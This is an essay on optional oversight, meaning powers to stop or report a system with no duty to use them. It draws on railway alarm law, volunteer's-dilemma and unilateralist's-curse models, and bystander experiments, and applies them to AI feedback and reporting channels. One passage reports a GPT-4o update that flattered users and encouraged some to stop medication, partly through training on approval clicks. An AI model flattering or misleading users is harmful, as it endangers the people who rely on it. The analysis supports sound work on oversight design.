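# Optional oversight: giving many people the power to stop or report an AI system, and none the duty

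## What it means to hold a power to intervene without a duty to use it

Optional oversight lets people stop a system or report a problem with it, without obliging them to do either. Railways have used it since the nineteenth century, and companies that run AI systems now use it too. A chatbot's users can flag an answer, outside researchers can report a flaw, and employees can take a concern to a regulator. Whether such arrangements make AI systems safer depends on what many people do when each is free to do nothing.

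The legal position of a passenger who smells smoke on a British train and can reach the alarm handle goes back to section 22 of the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*. The Act gave every railway company a duty to provide and maintain a means of communication between passengers and staff on any passenger train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping, with a penalty of up to ten pounds for each failure. Passengers had the power to use the equipment if they chose, but anyone who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause" was liable to a penalty of up to five pounds.

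The Strategic Rail Authority's *Railway Byelaws* (2005) follow the same pattern. A passenger may use marked emergency equipment in an emergency and commits an offence by activating it without reasonable cause, but the byelaw on general safety does not make it an offence to leave the equipment unused. South Western Railway, an English train operator, puts the penalty for deliberate misuse at £1,000, according to The Guildford Dragon, a local news site. In Ireland, the *Railway Safety Act 2005* allows a fine of up to €3,000, a month in prison, or both.

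Under these rules, therefore, only a passenger who acts takes a legal risk. "Reasonable cause" protects an honest mistake, so the risk is smaller than it looks from the size of the fines. Still, a passenger who is half sure has a few seconds to guess what a court would later find reasonable.

### Stop powers and report powers

The passenger is a holder, someone with the power to raise an alarm. The guard or driver is the receiver, who gets the alarm and decides what to do about it. How much the receiver decides depends on the equipment. If pulling the handle halts the train, the passenger has a stop power. If it only sounds a buzzer in the cab, the passenger has a report power, and the driver chooses whether to brake. The 1868 Act required only a means of communication, which is a report power, but in practice a report power can work much like a stop power. When someone sets off an alarm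 on a South Western Railway train, the train stands still while the guard walks through to investigate, and the trains behind it wait as well.

The power to stop a system works even when the person who receives reports is slow or distracted, but every mistaken stop delays everyone on the line. A mistaken report wastes only a few minutes of the recipient's time, but reporting achieves nothing until the recipient acts. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the setting determines which kind of control a person needs. A factory robot that works beside a human might need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, being able to disregard the output and forward problems to the provider might be enough. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button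 or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default.

Most of the AI versions are powers to report, and the most familiar is the feedback or report button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 generative AI products that asked users for feedback and found that the ways to give it were often hard to find and the wording unclear. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists Google's bounty form for security holes in its AI products and an OpenAI form for reporting content that breaks the company's policies. Employees can report through internal channels or, where the law protects them from retaliation, to a public authority. The stop button in a driverless car is closest to the train handle, because the passenger can use it to end the journey.

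None of these people is a designated overseer, a named person whose duty is to watch the system and intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight to include only designated overseers. They write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and divide responsibilities among them. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The interventions that Gaube and colleagues accept range from halting a process to flagging a case, so an ordinary user might take the same action as a designated overseer. But the user isn't watching for problems as an overseer is, and notices one only if they come across it.

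According to Sterz and colleagues, a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the causal power to change something, know enough about the situation to see what would help, control their own actions, and have intentions that fit the role. A working handle gives every passenger causal power, but the railway cannot count on any given passenger to meet the other conditions. That passenger may be asleep or may not know which noises are normal, and has no role for their intentions to fit. Optional oversight has to make up for this by giving the power to many people. Among several hundred passengers, somebody is probably awake near any smoke, although being in a crowd can also weaken each person's sense that they must act (diffusion of responsibility).

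An organisation can combine an optional power to report with a duty to respond. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of an AI model. The patients don't have to report anything, but it is the officer's job to deal with any reports they make.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The classic case for relying on outsiders comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that the US Congress did supervise federal agencies, but in a form overlooked by the many scholars who had concluded that it neglected the job. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agencies' work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and respond to the complaints.

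The obvious attraction is low cost. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate-student notes on the article, adds that legislators state their goals so vaguely that they have trouble detecting a violation until someone complains. That argument applies well to AI, where developers and regulators also struggle to specify harmful outputs in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that systems for reporting AI incidents can alert regulators to new dangers they had not listed beforehand, and may cost an agency less than continuous monitoring. It also notes that in existing schemes of this type, any duty to report typically falls on businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish.

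McCubbins returned to the subject ten years later in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), which compares the ways a legislator can find out what an agency is doing and the weaknesses of each. Direct monitoring takes a lot of time and defeats one of the main reasons for delegating the work. The agency's own officials know the most but may prefer not to share it. Informed outsiders spare the legislator the effort of monitoring, but anyone given the chance to report could also use it to mislead.

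In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on their model, Bawn (1994) agrees that the mere prospect of an alarm deters some misbehaviour by agencies. She adds that the people who sound fire alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so a receiver cannot assume they are telling the truth. The receiver can still find them credible if they gave something up to raise the alarm, face a penalty for lying, or are known to share the receiver's goals.

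The fine for misusing a train alarm discourages pranks and also makes each pull of the handle more believable, because a passenger who risks £1,000 is probably sincere. A user risks nothing by clicking thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, so a single click is much weaker evidence of a problem. But the fine also deters some passengers who sincerely suspect an emergency and aren't sure.

Fire alarms can shift the work of detection to outsiders, but the receiver still bears the cost of reading what they send. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

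### From seeing the problem to getting an answer

An alarm does some good only if someone sees the problem, recognises it as one, decides to act, and gets the alarm through to a receiver, who then does something about the problem.

The early part of this chain comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied bystanders in emergencies. *Empowering bystanders*, a paper on bullying in universities, describes how each stage of their model can fail. Distracted people do not notice the emergency. Ambiguous signs, or other people's calm faces, lead people to think it isn't serious. In a group, each person may assume that somebody else will take charge. People who do feel responsible may not know how to help, and those who know may hold back at the last moment for fear of embarrassment or retaliation.

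These losses compound. If four out of five problems got past each of the five steps, only about a third would get past all five. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites studies in which 68% of people noticed cyberbullying and 10% directly intervened. On those figures, roughly six in seven of the people who noticed did not intervene directly, though some may have helped indirectly.

Latané and Darley's model ends when the bystander acts, because the bystander is on the spot. Someone who files a report still depends on it reaching the receiver and on how the receiver responds. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them to a dangerous degree, even encouraging some to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*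 that users thought the behaviour bad enough to post about, and that OpenAI noticed because so many of them described the same problem. The company withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

The alarm had spread over social media, and Dai and colleagues point out that this route can miss other failures. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. The company may never learn on social media of a failure that affects a small group of users and doesn't make a popular post.

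ChatGPT had a feedback channel, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI later named a training signal based partly on those clicks as one of the causes of the flattery. OpenAI had received the clicks but used them to teach the model what people liked rather than to look for signs of harm.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

Four terms help in judging how well such a chain works. A miss is a real problem that no holder reports. The false alarm rate is the chance that a holder raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The base rate is how common real problems are among everything the holders see. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a real problem.

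Precision is the share of alarms that were necessary. It is easily confused with the false alarm rate, which is the share of uneventful occasions on which someone raises an alarm. If a train operator announces that 60% of its passenger alarms were unnecessary, its precision was 40%. To find the false alarm rate, the operator would also have to count all the times a passenger sat near a handle, nothing was wrong, and the passenger left it alone. There are so many of these that the rate would be tiny. The 60% also depends on who decides what was necessary. South Western Railway's examples of incorrect use include a passenger who was concerned about an unattended bag.

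Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are wrong. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) reports that South Wales Police, who were using facial recognition to look for suspects, had 2,451 false alarms, "a false alarm rate of 91.3%". A false alarm rate that high would mean that the system had flagged about nine out of ten innocent people who walked past the cameras. The percentage is evidently the share of alerts that were wrong, which implies about 2,685 alerts in all, about 234 of them correct, and a precision of 8.7%.

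The difference matters most when real problems are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI system's outputs is harmful, and users flag 30% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A million outputs then divide up as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Precision is 30 out of about 1,030, or close to 3%. Users leave 999 of every 1,000 harmless outputs alone, but there are so many harmless outputs that false alarms still far outnumber the real finds. If one output in 100 were harmful, the same habits would give a precision of about 75%.

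A deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use and receives the flags, should not ignore a channel just because 97 out of 100 flags are wrong. An output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful before anyone flags it, and about a 1 in 34 chance afterwards. Staff who read all 1,030 flagged outputs will find 30 harmful ones, whereas reading 1,030 random outputs would give them only about a one in ten chance of finding any. These figures illustrate the case for fire alarms (flags) over police patrols (random checks).

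The patrol still has the advantage that it can be used to estimate how many harmful outputs nobody flagged. The flags lead the deployer to 30 harmful outputs but not to the other 70. That estimate requires someone to search the unflagged outputs, and because only about one in 14,000 is harmful, they will have to read a great many.

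## What models predict when anyone may act and no one must

A problem can go unreported even when many people have seen it, because each may expect somebody else to report it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic light on a busy commuter route. One phone call to the authorities would help every driver, and a second call would add nothing. But if every driver expects another to call, nobody does. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann turned this situation into a game simple enough to solve in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

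### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose N holders all know about a problem, and one alarm is enough to fix it. A holder who raises the alarm takes a loss c, which might stand for lost time, embarrassment or the risk of a fine. If nobody raises it, every holder takes a larger loss, b. The holders decide at the same moment, without talking to one another.

A holder who is alone will act, since losing c is better than losing b. When there are other holders, each does best to act if nobody else will and to stay passive if somebody else will. One person could act while the rest rely on it, but strangers who cannot talk have no way of choosing that person. Game theorists therefore usually look for a solution in which every holder stays passive with the same probability, q. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) gives the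 following derivation.

1. A holder who acts loses c for certain.
2. A holder who stays passive loses b only if the other N − 1 holders are all passive too. The chance of that is q^(N−1), so the expected loss is b × q^(N−1).
3. The two losses must be equal. If acting were cheaper, everyone would act, and then each holder would do better to leave it to the others. If staying passive were cheaper, nobody would act, and then each would do better to act.
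4. Setting c = b × q^(N−1) gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
5. Nobody acts if all N holders stay passive, which has probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If a holder loses a tenth as much by raising the alarm as they would if no one raised it, c/b is 0.1 and the formulas give these results.

| Holders | Chance that a given holder acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
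| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Each additional person might act, but also gives everyone else more reason to hold back, and the second effect is slightly larger. In a large crowd, whatever its exact size, about 2.3 people act on average, and the chance that nobody acts is close to 10%.

Once a group has more than about ten holders, adding more hardly changes the chance that nobody acts, which approaches c/b. When c/b is 0.01, a very large group stays silent about 1% of the time, and when it is 0.5, about half the time. On this model, a company gains more by making its report button easier to find, which lowers c, than by doubling the number of people who have the button.

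In the solution, each holder loses c on average, the same as a person alone would, so none of them benefits from the presence of the others. Diekmann points out that this payoff is very low, and no better than a holder could secure by always acting.

The loss b counts only harm the holder cares about, whether to themselves or to other people. A chatbot user who has spotted a false answer is no longer in danger from it, so b may be smaller than the trouble of filling in a form. In that case the user would not report the answer even if they were the only person who could.

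The result also doesn't depend on people's fear of duplicating effort. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when any number of people may offer to help and only one of them has to do the job.

### Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility

Diekmann linked his game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané had described in bystanders. Psychologists use the phrase to mean a weakened sense of duty, but that weakening plays no part in the game. The holders care about the outcome as much in a crowd as they would alone, and they hold back because they hope to avoid the burden of acting.

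Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, distinguishes two explanations for the effect and suggests a way to tell which one applies. People who hope someone else will act would be expected to wait a while and then act if nobody has, whereas people who feel less responsible have no reason to wait and become less likely to act at all.

In the game's terms, diffusion of responsibility makes b shrink as the group grows, which could do far more damage than free-riding. Suppose concern were divided equally among N holders, so that each felt a loss of only b/N. With c/b at 0.1, ten holders would each feel a loss no bigger than the burden of acting, c, and nobody would act. With free-riding alone, all ten would stay silent less than 8% of the time.

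The two explanations are hard to tell apart by counting how many people help. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) reports that many sets of bystander data fit a rule in which the share of people who intervene falls in proportion to 1/N, as one would expect if responsibility spread evenly. But Diekmann's formula gives nearly the same curve in large groups, where each holder's chance of acting is about 2.3/(N − 1) at a cost ratio of 0.1. The 2026 paper offers another explanation, based on differences in how risky people find intervening and how much they dislike losses.

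### When a larger group does better

Diekmann assumes that everyone who can act is alike, and much of his pessimism about large groups depends on that assumption. Bergstrom and colleagues distinguish three types of people. "Let-me-do-it" types get enough satisfaction from doing a good deed themselves to outweigh the sacrifice, "last-resort" types would act only if nobody else did, and "no-not-me" types would rather leave the deed undone. Between 15% and 36% of the people in their experiment behaved as let-me-do-it types.

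In a large group, a much smaller share of holders who always act is enough. If 5% of holders always act and the other 95% never do, the chance that none of 100 holders acts is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, compared with 9.8% in Diekmann's game. Bergstrom and colleagues mention Wikipedia, where fewer than one user in a thousand is an active contributor.

Small groups may gain nothing from a minority who always act, because the others can free-ride on them. Suppose 5% of people always act, and the other 95% know this and weigh costs as the holders in Diekmann's model do. The 95% then act less often, by exactly enough to leave the chance that nobody acts unchanged. At a cost ratio of 0.1, this holds for groups of up to 45. In larger groups, someone from the minority is so likely to be present that the others stop acting altogether, and each additional holder then lowers the chance that nobody acts.

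Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When Are Groups Less Moral Than Individuals?*, adds to the game people who would not act even if they were alone. Whether someone in a group is more likely to act than a single person then depends on how common these people are. With the cost ratio again at 0.1, if 30% of people are willing to act, a lone holder acts 30% of the time, while somebody in a group of 100 acts about 90% of the time. If 95% are willing, the lone holder acts 95% of the time, but somebody in the group of 100 still acts only about 90% of the time. Campos-Mercade applies this to whistleblowing. A group of witnesses is more likely than a single witness to expose malpractice where few workers would risk retaliation, and less likely where most would.

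People may fear retaliation less when they act together, since a manager can punish one complainant more easily than thirty. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models situations in which each volunteer loses less as more people act. If that loss is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to produce at least one volunteer. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gets a similar reversal by assuming that people are somewhat averse to ambiguity, meaning risks whose odds they do not know. Small groups may still do worse as they grow, but in larger ones some people always volunteer.

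### Noticing the problem in the first place

In the models so far, every holder knows there is a problem. When people have to notice it first, having more holders helps. If each holder independently has a 4% chance of noticing, and everyone who notices raises the alarm, a group of 100 would miss only 0.96^100 of problems, or 1.7%.

That gain depends on people missing different things. Suppose instead that one problem in five is of a kind no holder can recognise, and that each holder has a 5% chance of noticing any of the rest. The average holder still has a 4% chance of noticing a given problem, but the group of 100 now misses 20.5% of problems, and adding more people cannot bring that below 20%. Chatbot users share a blind spot like this if the system invents a drug interaction that only a pharmacist would question.

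People can also miss a problem because others around them look calm. Models that treat each person's decision as independent leave this out. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* assumes independence and notes that a more sophisticated version would drop the assumption.

The N in these formulas is the number of people who come across the same problem, which for an AI system may be much smaller than the number of users. Everyone on a train may notice the same fire, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. The flattery in GPT-4o turned up in so many conversations that it was reported even if very few users were willing to report it. A fault that appears only in a rarely used language might reach a few dozen people, and if only 5% of users are willing to report, a group that size would often include none of them.

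Some faults are found only if somebody looks for them. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models voters who can each put effort into checking a claim and who pass on whatever they find. As voters gain more contacts, each makes less effort, because a contact may find the answer first. If successful searches tend to be quick, the extra searchers more than make up for the lost effort, but if success usually takes long work, better-connected voters end up knowing less. By the same reasoning, a large group of users should be good at catching a chatbot's insults and bad at catching a bias that shows only when someone compares hundreds of answers. Ginzburg suggests that a model of this type could also explain why experiments tend to confirm Diekmann's prediction about individuals but not his prediction about groups.

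### False alarms and the unilateralist's curse

If one alarm is enough to stop a system, a single false alarm will stop it. When each of N holders independently raises a false alarm with probability f, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Suppose each passenger would pull the emergency handle on 1 in 1,000 uneventful journeys, so f is 0.001. With 500 passengers, someone would pull it on 39% of those journeys, and with 1,000 passengers, on 63%.

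This sharply reduces precision. If one journey in 1,000 had a real emergency and somebody always raised the alarm when there was one, only about one in 400 of the 500-passenger trains with an alarm would have an emergency. The true figure might be better, because the formula assumes that f stays the same as the group grows. But f may fall, since someone with a vague worry has even more reason than someone who is certain to leave the matter to others.

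*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can launch an initiative, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful initiative goes ahead if even one agent overrates it enough to think it worthwhile. Suppose its true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one would is about 50%.

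Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which gets further from the truth with every agent added. This happens even though the average estimate may well become more accurate as the group grows, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to cases where any one member of a group can block something, such as a UN Security Council resolution that one permanent member can veto. An emergency handle closely fits this description because any passenger can use it to stop the journey. The power to report is much less exposed to the unilateralist's curse, provided that whoever receives a report checks it before stopping anything.

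One remedy is for people to demand stronger evidence when more of them can act. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where an initiative's true value is as likely to be negative as positive. A lone agent should go ahead if their estimate of the value is above zero, but each of two agents should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1.

For someone with an alarm to raise, this advice seems to conflict with the lesson of the volunteer's dilemma, that people in groups already hold back too much, because the two models describe different difficulties. In Diekmann's model, the people who can act know there is a problem but would rather someone else took on the burden of fixing it. In the unilateralist's curse, acting is no burden, but the agents do not know whether they should act. A passenger who smells something odd faces both difficulties, and doubt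 makes the free-riding worse. If every passenger puts the chance of a real fire at one in five, acting saves each of them only a fifth of b on average. A cost ratio of 0.1 then becomes 0.5, and nobody in a large crowd would raise the alarm in half of the real fires.

How much evidence a passenger should wait for depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo the action, and a stopped train can start again. A needless twenty-minute delay does much less harm than a missed fire, so a passenger shouldn't wait for much evidence. It is harder to say what a nurse should do with a button that shuts down an AI system on which the whole hospital relies, because a needless shutdown could also hurt patients. The general case for restraint is also disputed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points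 out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

A group could also avoid the unilateralist's curse by giving the decision to one member. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work nearly as well as the carefully calculated thresholds. But the group would then have no protection against that person's mistakes.

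### Who is to blame when nobody acts

Giving one person the decision also makes it clear whom to blame for the result. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that this is the only way to avoid sharing the blame when people act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did.

Under one definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if at some point they could have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. Suppose the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

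Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure for two people can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, someone who can bring about any outcome from the start. With more people, it must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can choose among all the outcomes. Roughly, if an early participant could have ruled out an outcome and a later one could also have avoided it, they share responsibility when it happens. To prevent that, early participants must be unable to rule anything out, which leaves the last one with the full choice. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous votes, and Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator.

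Letting anyone raise an alarm does not prevent diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the example of two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible for the deaths. Similarly, a burning train keeps going only if every passenger leaves the emergency handle alone, so all of them are responsible. Jiang and Naumov observe that if responsibility is diffused when people decide simultaneously, making them decide in turn cannot remove the diffusion.

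The same definition can leave nobody responsible for a needless stop, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Suppose that the passengers decide in turn and the first one pulls the handle for no good reason. That passenger could not have guaranteed that the train would keep going, because someone else might have pulled the handle later. Nobody else could have guaranteed it either. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure is free of such gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Railway law assigns blame the opposite way, since a passenger can be fined for stopping the train without reasonable cause but not for ignoring a fire.

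These theorems concern who deserves blame afterwards. Naumov and Tao say that diffusion of responsibility might lead to a bystander effect, but their proof does not predict how many people will stop or report a system. Being the only responsible person also does not help anyone notice a problem. If the receiver of reports can stop an AI system whether or not a report arrives, the receiver is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense. The receiver alone is then responsible for a failure to stop it, even if a hundred users saw the fault and did not report it.

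### What the models leave out

Diekmann thought his game had a definite answer only if the players could communicate freely. Passengers in the same carriage can agree in a few seconds that the one nearest the handle will pull it. Chatbot users usually don't know who else has encountered the same fault or whether anybody has reported it, so the version of the game without communication is more realistic for them.

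The basic game also leaves out time. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that people who can see what others are doing have to decide how long to wait before stepping in. Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, studies travellers who pass someone in trouble one after another. If the travellers are all alike, then beyond a certain level heavier traffic makes each less likely to stop, and the expected wait for help stays the same. If stopping is less of a burden for some than for others, heavier traffic shortens the wait. In Campos-Mercade's timed version of the volunteer's dilemma, a larger group of identical bystanders leaves the victim waiting longer. Even a short wait could matter a great deal when people have the power to stop an AI system. An alarm that somebody eventually raises counts as a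 success in Diekmann's formula, but it may come too late for the passengers in a burning carriage.

The formulas account for fear of reprisal only through c, and most versions assume that c is the same for everyone and smaller than b. An employee who could lose a career by reporting an employer may lose more by reporting than they would personally lose from the problem, while a colleague with another job lined up may lose almost nothing. Whether anyone reports then depends on who witnessed the problem, which a formula based on the number of witnesses cannot capture.

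The models also assume that an alarm works. A report works only if the receiver responds, and holders who doubt that have less reason to send one. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the receiver will ignore every report. Reporting then saves each of them only half of b on average, so a cost ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.2. In a large group, the chance that nobody reports rises from about 10% to about 20%. If they put the chance of a response at one in ten, the expected benefit of a report is no greater than its cost, and nobody sends one.

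## Experiments on whether people act when others could

After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, psychologists began testing whether people leave emergencies to one another. Newspapers had wrongly claimed that almost 40 neighbours watched and that none called the police. Later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it*, but the story had already prompted the best-known experiment on the subject.

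### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students hold a discussion over an intercom, so that they could hear but not see one another. One speaker then appeared to have an epileptic seizure. The seizure was staged, and each group had only one real participant. Some participants believed that only they could hear the victim, and others believed that one or four more people were listening.

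Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average time to report rose from 52 seconds for those who thought they were alone to 166 seconds for those who thought four others were listening. Measures of personality and background generally did not predict who would help.

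These percentages are for individual listeners. Each group had only one real participant, so Darley and Latané could not observe how often a victim with five real listeners would get help, and Kopányi-Peuker points out that one can only extrapolate. If five people each report with a probability of 31%, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. The same calculation gives 86% for two people at 62%, and the figure for the lone listener is 85%. On these figures, each listener became much less likely to report as the group grew, but the victim's chance of getting a report before the seizure ended hardly changed.

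### Each person's chance and the group's chance

The "bystander effect" is the drop in each person's chance of acting, p, when others could act too. Someone who runs a safety system cares more about the chance that anybody acts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n people who decide independently. Even a large fall in p need not lower that chance. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who would help half the time if alone. With three such people present, the victim is worse off only if each person's chance of helping falls below 21%. With seven, the threshold is 9.4%.

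One experiment put 252 people in groups of seven. Each had £10 and could give some of it to an eighth person, who had nothing. In half the groups, the computer randomly picked one of the people who had chosen to give and carried out that person's gift, so one giver was enough. In the other half, the computer picked one of the seven whether or not they had chosen to give, so nobody could rely on anybody else.

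When one giver was enough, 33% of people gave, compared with 44% in the other groups (p = 0.07, so the difference could be chance). Yet the recipient got something 89% of the time instead of 44%, and expected earnings rose from £1.44 to £2.42. The average gift among those who gave was slightly but not significantly smaller. Every group had seven members, so the experiment isolates the effect of being able to rely on others from any effect of simply having others present.

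The wider literature also shows different results for each person's chance of helping and the chance that anyone helps. In *When Are Groups Less Moral Than Individuals?*, Campos-Mercade cites two reviews that cover more than 200 experiments. People in groups were less likely to help in 89% of the studies in the first review, from 1981, and in 70% of those in the second, a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues. Campos-Mercade then calculated the chance that anyone would help in the 80 studies from the meta-analysis that allowed it. Help was more likely from a group than from a lone individual in 48 of them, and less likely in 32.

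Lone individuals tended to do better than groups in situations where more than about 80% of lone individuals helped. Campos-Mercade warns that part of this pattern may be an artefact. If a study by chance recruits unusually helpful people for its lone condition, it will show both a high rate of lone helping and an apparent advantage to being alone.

Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones. A likely reason is that danger is harder to mistake for something else, so people spend less time wondering whether to act. That would help explain why bystanders intervene so often in real public conflicts. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts. Campos-Mercade reports that, on average, people in need were more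 likely to get help when more bystanders were present.

The footage is consistent with the laboratory results. Nine in ten is the chance that at least one bystander steps in, and it can be that high even if most bystanders do nothing. If ten people are watching and each independently steps in 21% of the time, somebody steps in at nine conflicts out of ten. Public conflicts are also unusually favourable to intervention, because everyone nearby can see that something is wrong and whether anyone has dealt with it.

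### Waiting for somebody else

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* describes a laboratory game in which Campos-Mercade tried to distinguish free-riding from diffusion of responsibility by recording when people helped. Eighty people took part at the University of Copenhagen, and each stayed either a victim or a bystander throughout. A victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped. The first bystander to help paid 4 points, worth one Danish krone, or about 14 euro cents.

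In the first seven rounds, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. Bystanders knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so they could not misread the situation.

| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 60.7% | 17.9% | 11.1% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25.0% | 28.6% | 35.3% |
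| Victims who got help | 75.0% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Average wait for help (20 seconds if none came) | 5.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.2 s |

As free-riding predicts, most people who helped immediately when alone but not in a group chose to help later rather than never. Some bystanders in groups chose to help only after 16 seconds or more, when helping meant giving up 4 points to save the victim 4 or fewer. Campos-Mercade suggests that these bystanders did not want to think of themselves as people who never help, and hoped somebody else would help first.

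Victims with two or four bystanders were significantly more likely to get help than those with one. They also waited less time on average, but that difference could be due to chance. When the participants played seven more rounds against a running clock, the share of victims who got help again rose with group size, from 78.6% with one bystander to 87.5% with two and 92.2% with four. About 30% of bystanders never helped in any condition, and a larger group is less likely to consist only of such people.

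The average wait doesn't show that groups were less likely to provide immediate help. A lone bystander helped immediately 61% of the time, while at least one member of a group of two or four did so only 34% of the time. If the first moments matter most, as they might when an AI system is deleting files, one person who knows that nobody else can stop it may be safer than several who each wait for the others to act. A group is safer if the greater worry is that nobody will ever act.

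How much people rely on others to act also depends on what they expect those others to do. In the other paper, Campos-Mercade had 378 people at the University of Hamburg decide whether to pay €3 out of €10 so that another person would receive €5, which required only one payment. Over all rounds, people paid 56% of the time when deciding alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes.

After the first stage, Campos-Mercade assigned participants to pools of six and told them how many in their pool had paid when deciding alone. Among those who had paid, 69% paid again in pairs if their pool had few other payers, and 52% if nearly everyone in it had paid. In threes, the figures were 60% and 40%. When they decided alone, about 85% paid in either type of pool, so the lower rates in generous pairs and threes came from people counting on one another to pay rather than from becoming less generous.

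In the last stage, participants said what they would do for each possible make-up of the pool. When all six members were payers, the recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one person than from a pair, and 9 points more likely than from a group of three. When only one of the six was a payer, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get the money from a pair than from one person, and 29 points more likely from a group of three. The advantage shifted from groups to single people at about five payers in six, close to the 80% found in the reanalysis of older studies. For most powers to report AI problems, the share of holders willing to act is probably well below that, in which case giving the power to more people should help.

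### Teams of up to 300

Campos-Mercade's groups were much smaller than the user base of an AI product. Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about 100 people by connecting laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia over the internet. Each of the 648 participants made one choice without knowing the others' choices. If at least one person in a group volunteered, everyone in the group received €10. Each volunteer paid €5 or €8.

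| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% at €5, 41% at €8 |
| 15 | 20% | 11% | all 12 |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | both |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | both |

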